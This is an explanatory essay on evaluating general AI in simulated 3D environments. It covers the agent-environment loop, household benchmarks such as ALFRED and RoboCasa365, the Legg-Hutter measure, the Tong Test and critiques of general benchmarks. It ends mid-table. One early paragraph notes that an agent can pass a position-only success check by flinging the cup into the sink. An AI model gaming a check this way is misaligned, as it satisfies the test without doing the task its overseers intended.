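# Simulated 3D environments as a way to evaluate general AI: the argument and the objections

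## Simulated environments and the argument for testing AI in them

A simulated environment is a computer-run world that sends observations to an agent, the system under test, and changes in response to the agent's actions. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a trained neural network. Many simulated environments are three-dimensional, such as a kitchen, a maze or a stretch of terrain that the agent views through a virtual camera. Researchers train agents in these environments, and since about 2016 some have also proposed using them to measure general intelligence. They argue, roughly, that an agent there has to see, plan and adapt within a single task, while most AI benchmarks measure one skill.

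### How a test runs

A test of this kind runs as a loop. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) gave the loop a common software interface for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. An episode is a series of steps that starts from a random state and continues until the environment reaches an end state. The environment then resets for the next episode.

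Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, the maintained successor to Gym, write the same loop in symbols. A reset draws a starting state and returns an observation of it:

s ~ μ, o ~ O(s)

Each step then takes an action a and computes:

s′ ~ T(s, a), r = R(s, a, s′), o ~ O(s′)

Here s is the full state of the world, μ is the distribution of starting states, T is the rule by which the world changes, R is the reward rule, and O is the rule that turns a state into an observation. The tilde means "drawn at random from". The agent receives the observation o and the reward r, but never the state s.

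An environment is partially observable when the agent's observation leaves out some of the state. In ALFRED, a household benchmark by Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), the planning program that produced the example solutions had the position of every object in the house, while the agent gets only the view from its own camera. In *ReAcTree* (2025), which tests language-model agents in two household simulators, the agent observes what is in its current room, except for anything inside a closed container. An agent in this position has to search and keep track of where it has already searched. More generally, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a policy may need memory when the current observation is not enough to act on.

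In the task "put the cup in the sink", the reset places a simulated robot somewhere in a kitchen and a cup somewhere else, perhaps on the counter or behind a cabinet door. The first observation is a camera image with no cup in it. The agent turns left, the simulator updates the robot's position, and a new image comes back. Some steps later, the agent opens the cabinet, picks up the cup, carries it to the sink and drops it in.

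A success check then looks up the cup's position in the simulator's own records, so the test needs no human judge. In ALFRED, a task scores 1 if every object ends up in the right place and condition, and 0 otherwise. Shridhar and colleagues also report a partial score, which is the share of a task's conditions that the agent meets. "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions, and an agent that slices the potato but puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of them and scores 50%.

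Episodes also have to stop when the agent fails. ALFRED ends an episode after 1,000 steps or more than 10 failed actions, such as walking into a wall. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, where the state itself ends the episode, from truncation, where time runs out. The distinction can change what an agent learns to do. If a race terminates at the finish line, the agent isn't penalized for crashing just past it. Likewise, an agent that flings the cup into the sink passes a check of only the cup's position.

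### Where the cup task gets hard

The task requires perception because the agent has to pick out the cup in an image full of bowls and jars. It requires planning because the agent has to open the cabinet door before reaching in, and its hand has to be empty before it can grasp anything. If the kitchen is new and the cup is somewhere the agent has never seen one, the task also requires adaptation, which means coping with tasks, rules or surroundings that the agent did not meet in training.

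How much a household task tests vision, search, planning and grasping depends a great deal on the simulator. *ReAcTree*'s agents receive text taken straight from the simulator's records ("you see bathroom cabinet (1), bathroom counter (1), faucet (1)…"), so the task tests search and planning but barely tests vision. ALFRED's agents work from images and choose among 13 actions. To pick up a cup, they mark its pixels and issue one "pickup" command, and the simulator does the grasping.

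In *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), a set of 365 kitchen tasks, the policy has to do the grasping itself. It sends the robot twelve numbers 20 times a second, seven for the arm and gripper and five for the wheeled base and torso. Most example episodes last 10 to 60 seconds, or 200 to 1,200 rounds of the loop, compared with an average of 50 actions for an ALFRED example. The cup errand appears as PickPlaceCounterToSink, which an earlier robotics paper, *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), defines as picking an object from the counter and placing it in the sink. It is one of 65 "atomic" tasks, which exercise a single skill. The other 300 chain several skills together. *SCOPER* (2026), a test of how agents observe, judge and recover from errors, includes a chained version of much the same errand, in which the agent has to find the dirty mug, get it to the faucet, wash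 it and put it away.

Nasiriany and colleagues trained four robot policies on 300 of their tasks and tested them on 50. The best, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, succeeded on 43.0% of attempts at atomic tasks, 9.6% at chained tasks it had trained on, and 4.4% at chained tasks it had not. The chained tasks have between 2 and 15 parts, so failures at individual skills could explain the drop from 43.0% to 9.6% without any failure of planning. If each skill works 43% of the time, two in a row work about 18% of the time and three about 8%. The drop from 9.6% to 4.4% can reasonably be attributed to difficulty adapting to new tasks, since the team ran all of these tests in the training kitchens and only the tasks were new.

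### The contrast with image classification

A narrow benchmark tests one skill on a fixed set of items. The best-known example is image classification. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li introduced in 2009, tests whether a system can name what a picture shows. A classifier gets a photograph of a cup and returns "cup", and its answer has no effect on which photograph it gets next.

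In a simulated kitchen, a mistake changes the rest of the test. If an agent mistakes a bowl for the cup and picks it up, everything it observes afterwards follows from that error. Some mistakes cannot be undone. Shridhar and colleagues mention an agent that slices the only apple in the house when the task was to clean an apple and put it in the refrigerator. The agent also chooses what it will see next, which no classifier does. Li's interests moved in this direction after ImageNet because, as Li explains in Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways*, vision in animals always belongs to a body that moves and handles things. *A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same shift across the field, from "internet AI", which learns from collected images and text, to "embodied AI", which learns by acting through a physical or virtual body.

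Unlike simulated environments, a fixed test set lets organizers hide the answers and give every entrant the same test. Brockman and colleagues admitted that Gym had no easy equivalent. To check that an agent had not merely fitted itself to the published environments, someone would have to run each entrant's code in unseen ones, which takes a lot of computing. They instead asked entrants for write-ups and source code, and left the judgement to readers.

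### What computes the world

*Unity* (Juliani, Berges and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the environment, the space in which the agent acts, from the simulator, the software that computes it. Three types of software do this job. A game engine, such as Unity or the older Quake III engine, draws the scene, moves the objects and runs the rules of the game in one package. A physics engine, such as MuJoCo, computes how jointed bodies move and collide, usually with simpler graphics. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the next observation from past observations and an action, so it can stand in for a simulator.

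Game engines and physics engines often work together. Unity uses a separate engine for physics, and plug-ins allow that engine to be MuJoCo. RoboCasa365 simulates the physics of its kitchens in MuJoCo and renders them on a graphics card. A simulator described as having physics may model little of it. Of the nine simulators from 2016 to 2020 that Duan and colleagues compared, only ThreeDWorld modelled cloth, fluids and soft bodies. The other eight could simulate a cup falling into a sink, but not liquid being poured from it.

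### The platforms of 2016 and the move to Unity

Games have served as tests for AI since the early chess and checkers programs. In 2016, three organizations released platforms meant to test more than skill at a single game. Microsoft Research opened Project Malmo, which lets programs act inside the building game Minecraft, to everyone in July. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) presents it as a place to develop flexible agents that learn many different tasks. DeepMind Lab followed on 3 December and OpenAI's Universe on 5 December (Scientific American, *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs*). Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, called environments and computation, rather than static datasets, AI's "new strategic battleground" in his newsletter *Import AI* (2016).

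DeepMind Lab runs on the Quake III engine. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) describes levels in which an agent gathers fruit, finds its way through mazes or plays laser tag, always from a first-person view. In one level, an algorithm builds a new maze for every three-minute episode, a technique called procedural generation. The game pauses after each observation until the agent acts.

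OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) offered about a thousand environments through one interface, in which agents received screen pixels and sent keyboard and mouse commands. The environments ran without pausing for the agent, which also had to cope with network lag. Universe was much less of a 3D world than comparable platforms, since most of its environments were small Flash games, and only 100 of those came with a reward function. OpenAI wanted breadth. It took ImageNet as its model, where error rates had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, and hoped for a similar fall on a test of general ability. There was reason to want breadth. José Hernández-Orallo, who designs measures of machine intelligence, said in a Nature report republished by Scientific American that a network of the time could learn to run a maze and then be "completely lost" if someone changed the maze's colour.

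Each platform built on a single game also had that game's limits. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020), a paper from DeepMind, credits DeepMind Lab with good work on navigation and on experiments borrowed from psychology. But it says that Lab's fixed first-person view and primitive physics narrowed the range of possible experiments, which made it less suitable for evaluating general intelligence. DeepMind's engineers chose Unity, a commercial engine designed for all kinds of games.

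In Ward and colleagues' system, an agent controls an avatar with sensors and actuators, and a separate "task" sets the reward, the start and end of episodes, and the passage of time. A designer can therefore put several tasks in one scene. In one building game, the agent places a block, and the simulation runs until a rolling ball comes to rest before the agent receives its next observation. A Minecraft world works the same way everywhere, which makes it easier for an agent to apply what it learned in one task to the next. Ward and colleagues accept losing this advantage by using a collection of unrelated Unity worlds.

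Juliani and colleagues had already made a broader case for the same engine. They called Unity a "general platform" and Malmo and DeepMind Lab only "domain-specific" ones, but they worked for Unity Technologies, which makes the engine, so their judgment is not neutral. DeepMind's choice of Unity is better evidence, because DeepMind was a user. The more lasting contribution from Juliani and colleagues is a list of four ways in which an environment can be complex, which applies to any simulator.

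| Axis | What it covers | The cup task, made harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory | Richness of images, sound and other input | A glass cup on a cluttered, badly lit counter |
| Physical | How bodies move, touch and deform | The cup is full and must not spill |
| Task logic | Size of the search, layers of sub-tasks, variation between episodes | The sink is full of dishes that belong in the dishwasher |
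| Social | Other agents to work with or against | Someone else is tidying up and keeps moving the cup |

An environment can be highly complex on one axis and close to zero on the rest. Juliani and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, which has almost no sensory or physical complexity but is difficult because positions have many possible continuations and are hard to judge. MuJoCo has high physical complexity and low sensory complexity.

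### The argument in five premises

Much of the case for these platforms is already on the first pages of *DeepMind Lab*. Beattie and colleagues begin from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of general intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They set robots aside as slow and expensive, and they present vision, navigation, planning and unaided learning as challenges that one platform can pose together. Written out in full, with the steps that such papers tend to leave unstated, the argument has five premises:

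1. General intelligence shows itself as success across many environments.
2. Virtual 3D worlds are a good and practicable source of such environments.
3. One such world can test perception, planning and adaptation together.
4. Scores in these worlds reveal underlying abilities, beyond skill at the particular tests.
5. The results hold in the physical world.

Some of these premises matter more than others. If premise 3 fails, evaluators can still adopt a weaker proposal and test separate abilities in separate worlds. If premise 2 fails, they can look for variety elsewhere, as OpenAI did with web browsers and Flash games. If premise 4 fails, there is no similar fallback, because a high score in a simulated kitchen shows only that the agent performs well in that kitchen.

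The argument needs premise 5 only for claims about physical behaviour. Premises 1 to 4 are enough to judge which of two agents adapts better to unfamiliar rules. Claiming that a robot which clears a simulated counter will clear a real one also requires premise 5, because of the reality gap, the differences between a simulation and the physical world that change how an agent performs. Nasiriany and colleagues need premise 5 because they want to know how close robots are to doing everyday work in people's homes. Beattie and colleagues, whose environments include laser tag and launch pads in space, can mostly do without it.

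## General intelligence as success across many environments

Premise 1 is that general intelligence shows itself as success across many environments. Few researchers would dispute this as a rough description. But turning it into a score requires deciding which environments to include and how much weight to give each one, and those decisions can change which agent ranks highest.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

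Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wrote the premise as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

To get an agent's score, one runs it in every environment, multiplies its expected reward in each by a weight, and adds up the results. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence", a single number.
- μ is a whole environment, including its goal. (In Gymnasium's notation, μ was only the distribution of starting states.) Given everything that has happened so far, μ supplies the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
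- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit in the environment's shortest description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit description has a weight of 1/2,048.

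Some such weighting is unavoidable, because E has infinitely many members and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward it. A test-taker who has to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

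The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others, so its Υ is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and takes that action 90% of the time.

### Why nobody can compute it

Suppose someone has found a 50-bit program that describes an environment. To show that the environment's complexity, K, is exactly 50, they would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs keep running without producing anything, and no general method can determine whether a given program will finish. A search can therefore show that K is at most 50, but in general it can't establish the exact value. A real test also can't evaluate the whole sum, because it has infinitely many terms.

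Legg and Hutter accept all this, because they offer Υ as a definition, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, because no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence is random either. If "random" meant "passes these particular checks", someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest running the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with something computable, such as a measure that also counts a program's running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) developed an approximation, but noted that getting from the definition to a practical test isn't straightforward.

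Legg and Hutter's formal measure offers little support for testing agents in 3D worlds, because its environments are randomly generated programs and the short ones carry most of the weight. A furnished kitchen with working physics probably needs well over 10,000 bits on an ordinary computer. At 10,000 bits, the equivalent of about 1,250 characters of text, an environment's weight is a decimal point followed by some 3,000 zeros. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more generally that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the ones at 100 or below. Advocates of 3D worlds, such as Beattie and colleagues, can borrow Legg and Hutter's informal definition but not the weights in the formal measure.

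### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Take three environments: a coin-guessing game, a maze and a kitchen. Agent A masters the guessing game and fails at the other two. Agent B does the opposite. Suppose that in one description language the environments have complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A second language has ready-made commands for rooms and objects but none for coins, and there the complexities are 5, 3 and 2. (Real environments would need far more bits, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

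| | A's reward | B's reward | Weight in language 1 | Weight in language 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing game | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| Maze | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| A's total | | | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| B's total | | | 0.156 | 0.375 |

Although neither agent changes its behaviour, A leads B by 0.25 to 0.156 in the first language, and B leads A by 0.375 to 0.031 in the second.

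A theorem limits how much an environment's complexity can differ between two programming languages. Any program in one language will run in the other with a translator in front of it, so switching languages can increase complexity by at most the length of the translator. No complexity in the example changes by more than three bits, but a three-bit change still makes a weight eight times larger or smaller. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference computer can reorder agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the computers are simple.

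Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference computer puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also proved that another choice can put the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction has the highest possible Υ on its own reference computer, arbitrarily close to the minimum. The proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and all the others share the remaining 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001.

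Leike and Hutter agree that such weights look unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural ones, so they call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". Another of their theorems shows that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. This is because, if two agents ever earn different rewards, each does better than the other in some environment. Any ranking of agents across all computable environments therefore depends partly on the weights.

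### "All tasks" and the tasks people choose

The same problem affects tests that don't use Kolmogorov complexity. In *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (2017), Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues reviewed the new platforms of the time, including Malmo, Universe and DeepMind Lab. They objected that "all tasks" is meaningless without a probability distribution over those tasks. They mention Legg and Hutter's weights and two alternatives.

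One option is to weight tasks by difficulty, defined as the complexity of a task's simplest solution. This can differ greatly from the complexity of the environment. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate world that gives full reward whatever the agent does. Describing it takes a long program, but any policy solves it. Weighting by difficulty treats that world as trivial, which seems right. However, an evaluator must choose a language in which to measure the complexity of solutions, so the weights still depend on that choice. It also remains open how much an easy task should count relative to a hard one.

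The other alternative is to use the tasks that humans and other animals face every day. This is the natural choice for household robots, and the only one of the three weightings that obviously favours kitchens. It also makes premise 1 more modest, because success then shows competence only at the kinds of things people and animals do. Someone has to find out what those things are and how often they come up. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid anything so human-centred. They even wondered whether humans would score very well on Υ, since much of the brain is specialized for information from the human senses.

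Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, including Katja Hofmann, who had helped to build Malmo, found that the platforms of 2016 followed none of these schemes. The tasks formed an "unstructured collection", with no clear criteria for including or weighting a task. In *COMMAI*, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) warned that pooling many existing games and programs produces a "ragtag collection of benchmarks" with no unified goal. They preferred tasks that build on one another. In their test, the agent reads a description of a pattern of letters and then must recognize or produce strings that match it. The patterns get more complicated over time, so an agent that reuses what it has learned should need less practice on each new one.

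An evaluator who averages over a pool of tasks has still chosen weights, because each kind of task counts in proportion to its share of the pool. In Nasiriany and colleagues' simulated kitchens, the best robot policy scored 43.0% on single-skill tasks and 4.4% on unfamiliar chained tasks. Its average would be 23.7% if the pool held equal numbers of each, and 8.3% if it held nine chained tasks for every single-skill one.

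### The Tong Test

Some researchers have tried to get away from fixed lists of tasks altogether. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, propose a test for general AI in a virtual world of rooms, objects and people. ("Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general".) They define a task as a pair of sets of states:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

Each set contains every state s of the world that has the right values on a list of k features:

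φ = { s : f₁(s) = t₁, …, f_k(s) = t_k }

Putting a cup in the sink can be defined with one feature, whether the cup is in the sink. The initial set contains every state where it isn't, and the target set contains every state where it is. Peng and colleagues use sets because tasks in a rich world rarely start or end in exactly the same state twice. A feature can also describe a belief, such as where another person thinks the cup is, so the definition can cover social tasks. Xu and Ren (2022) earlier defined a problem in much the same way in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, but with one current state and one target state.

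Peng and colleagues then ask how many tasks a system must be able to do to count as general. They argue that if N tasks aren't enough, N + 1 aren't either. Repeating this step from a single task leads to the conclusion that no finite number is enough. Humans, they say, can perform an infinite number of tasks that nobody defined beforehand, and a general AI must be able to do so too.

The argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, which reasons that one grain of sand isn't a heap and adding one grain never makes a heap, so no amount of sand is a heap. A little sand still differs from a lot, even without a sharp boundary between them, and generality can plausibly come in degrees too. The argument also fails to distinguish the number of tasks an agent can do from the number a test has to contain. A child who has learned to add can add infinitely many pairs of numbers, and a teacher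 can find this out with twenty sums.

In practice, Peng and colleagues accept a finite test. Their proposed platform represents a scene as a graph of objects, relations and changeable properties, such as how full a cup is. The generator samples a starting configuration and a target configuration (cup empty, cup full) and builds a 3D scene to match. Evaluators run a finite selection of these tasks and record the highest of five levels that the agent reaches in vision, language, reasoning, motor skills, learning and values. To test values, they give the agent no instructions. They might leave a cup at the edge of a table and see whether the agent moves it to safety. The scenes have to be new each time so that agents can't overfit to them. This prevents memorization better than a fixed test set does, but the N + 1 argument concerns a different problem.

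### Whether one engine can escape the objection

An evaluation with unlimited tasks still needs a task distribution. A generator that only varied where on the table the cup should go would have infinitely many tasks in theory, but an agent that could do one of them could probably do nearly all of them. Peng and colleagues list DeepMind Lab among the platforms that cannot generate infinite tasks, yet one of its levels already built a new maze for every episode. If endless mazes are a poor test of general intelligence, it is because the tasks are too similar.

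Suppose that a generator draws 1,000 tasks independently and an agent succeeds at 400. The agent's estimated success rate across all the tasks the generator could produce is then about 40%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Running a million tasks would cut the standard error to about 0.05 points, but it would provide no information about tasks that the generator never produces. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) describes procedural generation in these terms, as a way to create new tasks from a predefined distribution.

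A single engine restricts that distribution further, since every task shares the engine's physics, object library and set of actions. If the engine can't simulate liquids, for instance, no generator running on it can produce a task that involves pouring them.

One response is to generate the rules of the world as well as its contents. Xu and Ren suggest having an algorithm generate the laws of cause and effect, for example by choosing random coefficients for the equation that governs how two objects interact. Low-level laws would stay fixed while higher-level ones kept changing, much as the physics of particles stays the same while the weather changes. They worry about what they call the trap of developers' experience. Once developers have seen a problem, they can solve it themselves and build the solution into the agent, so the test measures the developers' ability instead of the agent's.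 Developers' knowledge of the real world would be of little use in an invented one. But Xu and Ren offer only a conceptual design, and a world that strange would also lose the resemblance to daily life that made kitchens attractive.

In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) propose changing the rules while the agent is playing. For example, the rook might start to move like a bishop halfway through a game of chess. Knightian uncertainty is an economics term for situations in which nobody can put probabilities on what might happen. In their benchmark, an agent trains on standard chess, moves on to variants with shuffled starting positions or new pieces, and then has to play poker or backgammon after seeing only about five to ten demonstration games. They criticize earlier open-ended tests for allowing only slight shifts between training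 and testing.

A designer still writes the list of possible changes, so these tests also draw from a distribution. Their advantage is that the distribution is secret, so neither the agent nor its developers can prepare for it. A single engine could provide some of this secrecy if its owners hid part of the generator, including rules and kinds of task that appear only in the test. It would then test adaptation better, though only within the range of worlds the engine can build.

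### Learning efficiency as an alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by success. Developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by adding enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may show little about the system itself. A person who plays chess well must have used general intelligence to learn it, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may have acquired its skill in some other way. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalize.

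Suppose two robots both reach 90% success in an unfamiliar kitchen, one after a million practice episodes and the other after a hundred. A test of final success gives them the same score, but if they started with the same built-in knowledge, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The Legg-Hutter measure also penalizes slow learning during the test, since it counts rewards from the first step. Unlike Chollet's definition, however, it does not lower the score of an agent that arrives with all the relevant knowledge.

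Chollet also distinguishes local from broad generalization. Local generalization means handling new examples from a known distribution, such as new photographs of cats. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations that the developers didn't foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't make it a test of broad generalization if the developers know the tasks in advance, a criticism Chollet applies to Malmo, among others. The video-game tests CoinRun and Obstacle Tower generate new levels, but the levels come from a known distribution, so they still test local generalization. The Tong Test's new scenes would have the same weakness if developers could train on the generator.

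*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, agrees that efficiency in acquiring skills is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole notion reduces to it. That seems fair, since an experienced nurse who handles an emergency well is using intelligence even without learning anything new. This efficiency is also hard to measure. A simulator can log every step of practice inside it, but not what a model learned beforehand from web text and video, which for current models is a large share of the relevant experience. Chollet's definition also refers to a scope of tasks, so someone still has to choose the tasks.

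### The objection that no benchmark is general

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that the idea of a general benchmark is a mistake. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms include one for carrots and one for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that general benchmarks are just as specific, finite and dependent on context as the museum.

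Raji and colleagues draw their evidence from how researchers built two famous benchmarks. The creators of GLUE, a test of language understanding, started with about 30 proposals from colleagues and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. In ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues see this as a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They don't think a bigger benchmark would help. The two benchmarks were also presented as tests of only general vision or general language understanding, which are narrower than general intelligence.

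Defenders of simulated environments can point out that Raji and colleagues confined their critique to benchmarks made from datasets and said little about games. A simulator can produce new test items and respond to what the agent does, so the complaint about finite data applies less to it. The complaint about arbitrary selection still applies in full, because someone has to choose the objects and chores in a simulated kitchen, and may choose them based on which 3D models are available.

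Another reply is that every test is finite, including human intelligence tests. Those tests support conclusions about broad abilities because they use varied tasks that the test-takers haven't practised, along with statistical models for inferring an ability from a pattern of answers. But these conclusions also depend on the test-taker being human. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could earn a respectable IQ score with a few special-purpose algorithms and be nearly useless at anything else. An AI test therefore has to ensure that its tasks are new to the system, which designers of human tests can largely take for granted.

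Sampling also requires a well-defined population. Twenty sums can show whether a child can add because they are drawn from the set of all sums, but there is no comparably well-defined set of "everything an intelligent agent might do". Raji and colleagues are therefore right to object to benchmarks that claim generality without qualification. They do not object to tests of concrete, well-scoped tasks, and premise 1 can still hold if it is limited to a stated range of environments and to tasks that neither the agent nor its developers have seen. The designers of a household test, for instance, would have to state whose homes it represents, which chores it includes and how much each one counts.

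## Why virtual 3D worlds rather than text or robots

Premise 2 is that virtual 3D worlds are a good and practical source of the varied environments required by premise 1. The obvious alternatives are text and robots. Text is cheaper to produce and grade, and robots act in the physical world, so their results don't depend on a simulation being accurate. Advocates of 3D worlds therefore have to show that text leaves out something important and that robots are too impractical.

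### The grounding argument against text

Kiela, Bulat and colleagues (2016) argue in *Virtual Embodiment* that a machine can't learn what words mean from other words alone. They start from the grounding problem, which is that defining symbols only through other symbols is circular. Someone trying to learn Chinese from just a Chinese dictionary would look up an unfamiliar word and find more unfamiliar words. In Kiela and colleagues' view, the language software of the time had the same problem because it represented each word by the words that tend to appear near it. It might place "cup" close to "saucer" and "tea" without connecting any of these words to the thing it names.

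According to embodiment theories in cognitive science, people escape the circle because their concepts rest on seeing, touching and moving. Kiela and colleagues say that to teach a machine the meaning of "bumping into a wall", we simply have to make it bump into walls repeatedly. Adding photographs to the training text helps only partly, because a photograph doesn't change over time and a learner can't act on it. Video does change over time, but a learner still can't interact with it, and children learn the basics of language by interacting with their surroundings.

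In their paper on DeepMind Lab, Beattie and colleagues point out that all known general intelligence arose through evolution, development and learning, in creatures with animal senses and subject to real physics. They think a potentially large share of that intelligence comes from the richness of the creatures' surroundings and probably wouldn't arise without it. The known cases are suggestive, but they share too many features, including a need for food, to show which ones intelligence requires.

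Both arguments are mainly about how intelligence develops, and a test doesn't have to resemble the training. Even if an agent has to handle cups to learn what "cup" means, written questions might be enough to check that it has learned. The grounding argument supports testing in 3D worlds only if we also assume that written answers aren't enough to tell understanding from a good imitation of it. A simpler reason to use 3D worlds is that some abilities consist in doing things, and an agent that writes excellent instructions for finding a cup can still fail to find one itself.

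### The practical argument against robots

A physical robot would satisfy the grounding argument best, and some roboticists, such as Rodney Brooks, have argued for studying intelligence that way. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (Togelius, 2016) explains why this is hard in practice. Togelius, a games researcher, began a doctorate planning to evolve robot software that learned from its mistakes. A robot would have had to try each task thousands of times, and each attempt might have taken a few minutes. At three minutes each, 2,000 attempts would take 100 hours.

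The robot would usually break down during such an experiment. Even a working robot might behave differently as its batteries ran down or its motors warmed up. This is a particular problem for testing, because two agents run on the same robot at different battery levels haven't taken quite the same test. Studying more complex intelligence would have required a more complex robot in more complex surroundings, with higher costs and more breakdowns. Togelius turned to video games, many of which can run much faster than real time.

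Beattie and colleagues ran one DeepMind Lab maze at about 1,000 frames per second on a desktop computer with a graphics card, using images of 84 by 84 pixels. That would be about 16 times real time for a game that normally shows 60 frames per second. Without the graphics card, and with images of 320 by 240 pixels, the same maze ran at only 27 frames per second. A more detailed world can therefore lose much of the speed advantage.

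Kiela and colleagues list five advantages of virtual bodies over physical ones:

1. The complexity of the world can grow along with the abilities of the agents. A designer can start with an empty room and add doors, tools and other agents later.
2. Researchers can start now and still have hard problems decades later, because a richer world raises the ceiling on performance.
3. Agents can learn from people and from one another, so researchers can improve them quickly and in small steps.
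4. Agents can practise together without a person supervising every interaction.
5. Researchers can study ethical questions about how agents behave without any immediate damage in the physical world.

Kiela and colleagues propose a scale of increasing complexity from Type 0 to Type 5. A Type 0 agent performs basic actions and has at least some direct access to the true state of the world. A Type 1 agent has no such access and must rely on its senses. Type 2 adds planning and strategy. A Type 5 agent pursues several goals at once, communicates with others and carries out sophisticated plans in an unpredictable world, which they equate with what animals do. In 2016 they judged that most recent work had not gone beyond Type 1.

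These are good reasons to prefer software to hardware, but not to prefer three dimensions. A text adventure also runs quickly, never wears out, can be extended room by room and harms nobody. Togelius himself proposed mostly two-dimensional games. In the General Video Game Playing Competition, which he helped to design, each program plays ten games that only the organizers have seen. The games resemble arcade titles from the early 1980s, and a simple description language makes new ones easy to write. He mainly wanted variety and novelty, and two-dimensional games can provide both. New 3D games usually take more work to build, so an evaluator with a fixed budget would get fewer of them.

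The case for 3D environments depends on their resemblance to the physical world. Scientific American gave this reason in 2016, when it called first-person 3D games a much closer approximation to the real world than flat Atari games. This resemblance is useful for testing how an agent handles space, objects and obstructed views, but it matters much less for testing whether an agent can learn unfamiliar rules.

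### The AGI preschool

Several years before the platforms of 2016, Bugaj and Goertzel (2009) set out a fairly concrete version of the idea in *AGI Preschool*. They proposed teaching and testing early-stage artificial general intelligence (AGI) in environments loosely modelled on human preschools, and described how to build them in online virtual worlds. According to *Paper Summary*, a reader's review of the proposal, the curriculum combines children's subjects such as language, logic, handling objects and social skills. People would join in through avatars, and a physics engine would make the objects behave realistically.

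Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, developed the preschool further as part of a research roadmap. (Ben Goertzel was one of the twelve authors.) They furnish it with "learning centers": a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, a collection of objects to handle, a space for kicking and throwing balls, and a drama corner where the agent watches and acts out roles. The agent doesn't have to imitate a child exactly, only to show similar kinds of thinking. Their reasons for choosing a preschool are that a young child's activities mix perception, movement, language, social life and imagination, and that child psychologists already have many tests for them. They give these examples of tasks, some for a virtual agent and some for a robot:

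| Setting | Ability | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual preschool | Learning through dialogue | Learn to build a block pyramid faster with spoken instructions than from imitation and reward alone |
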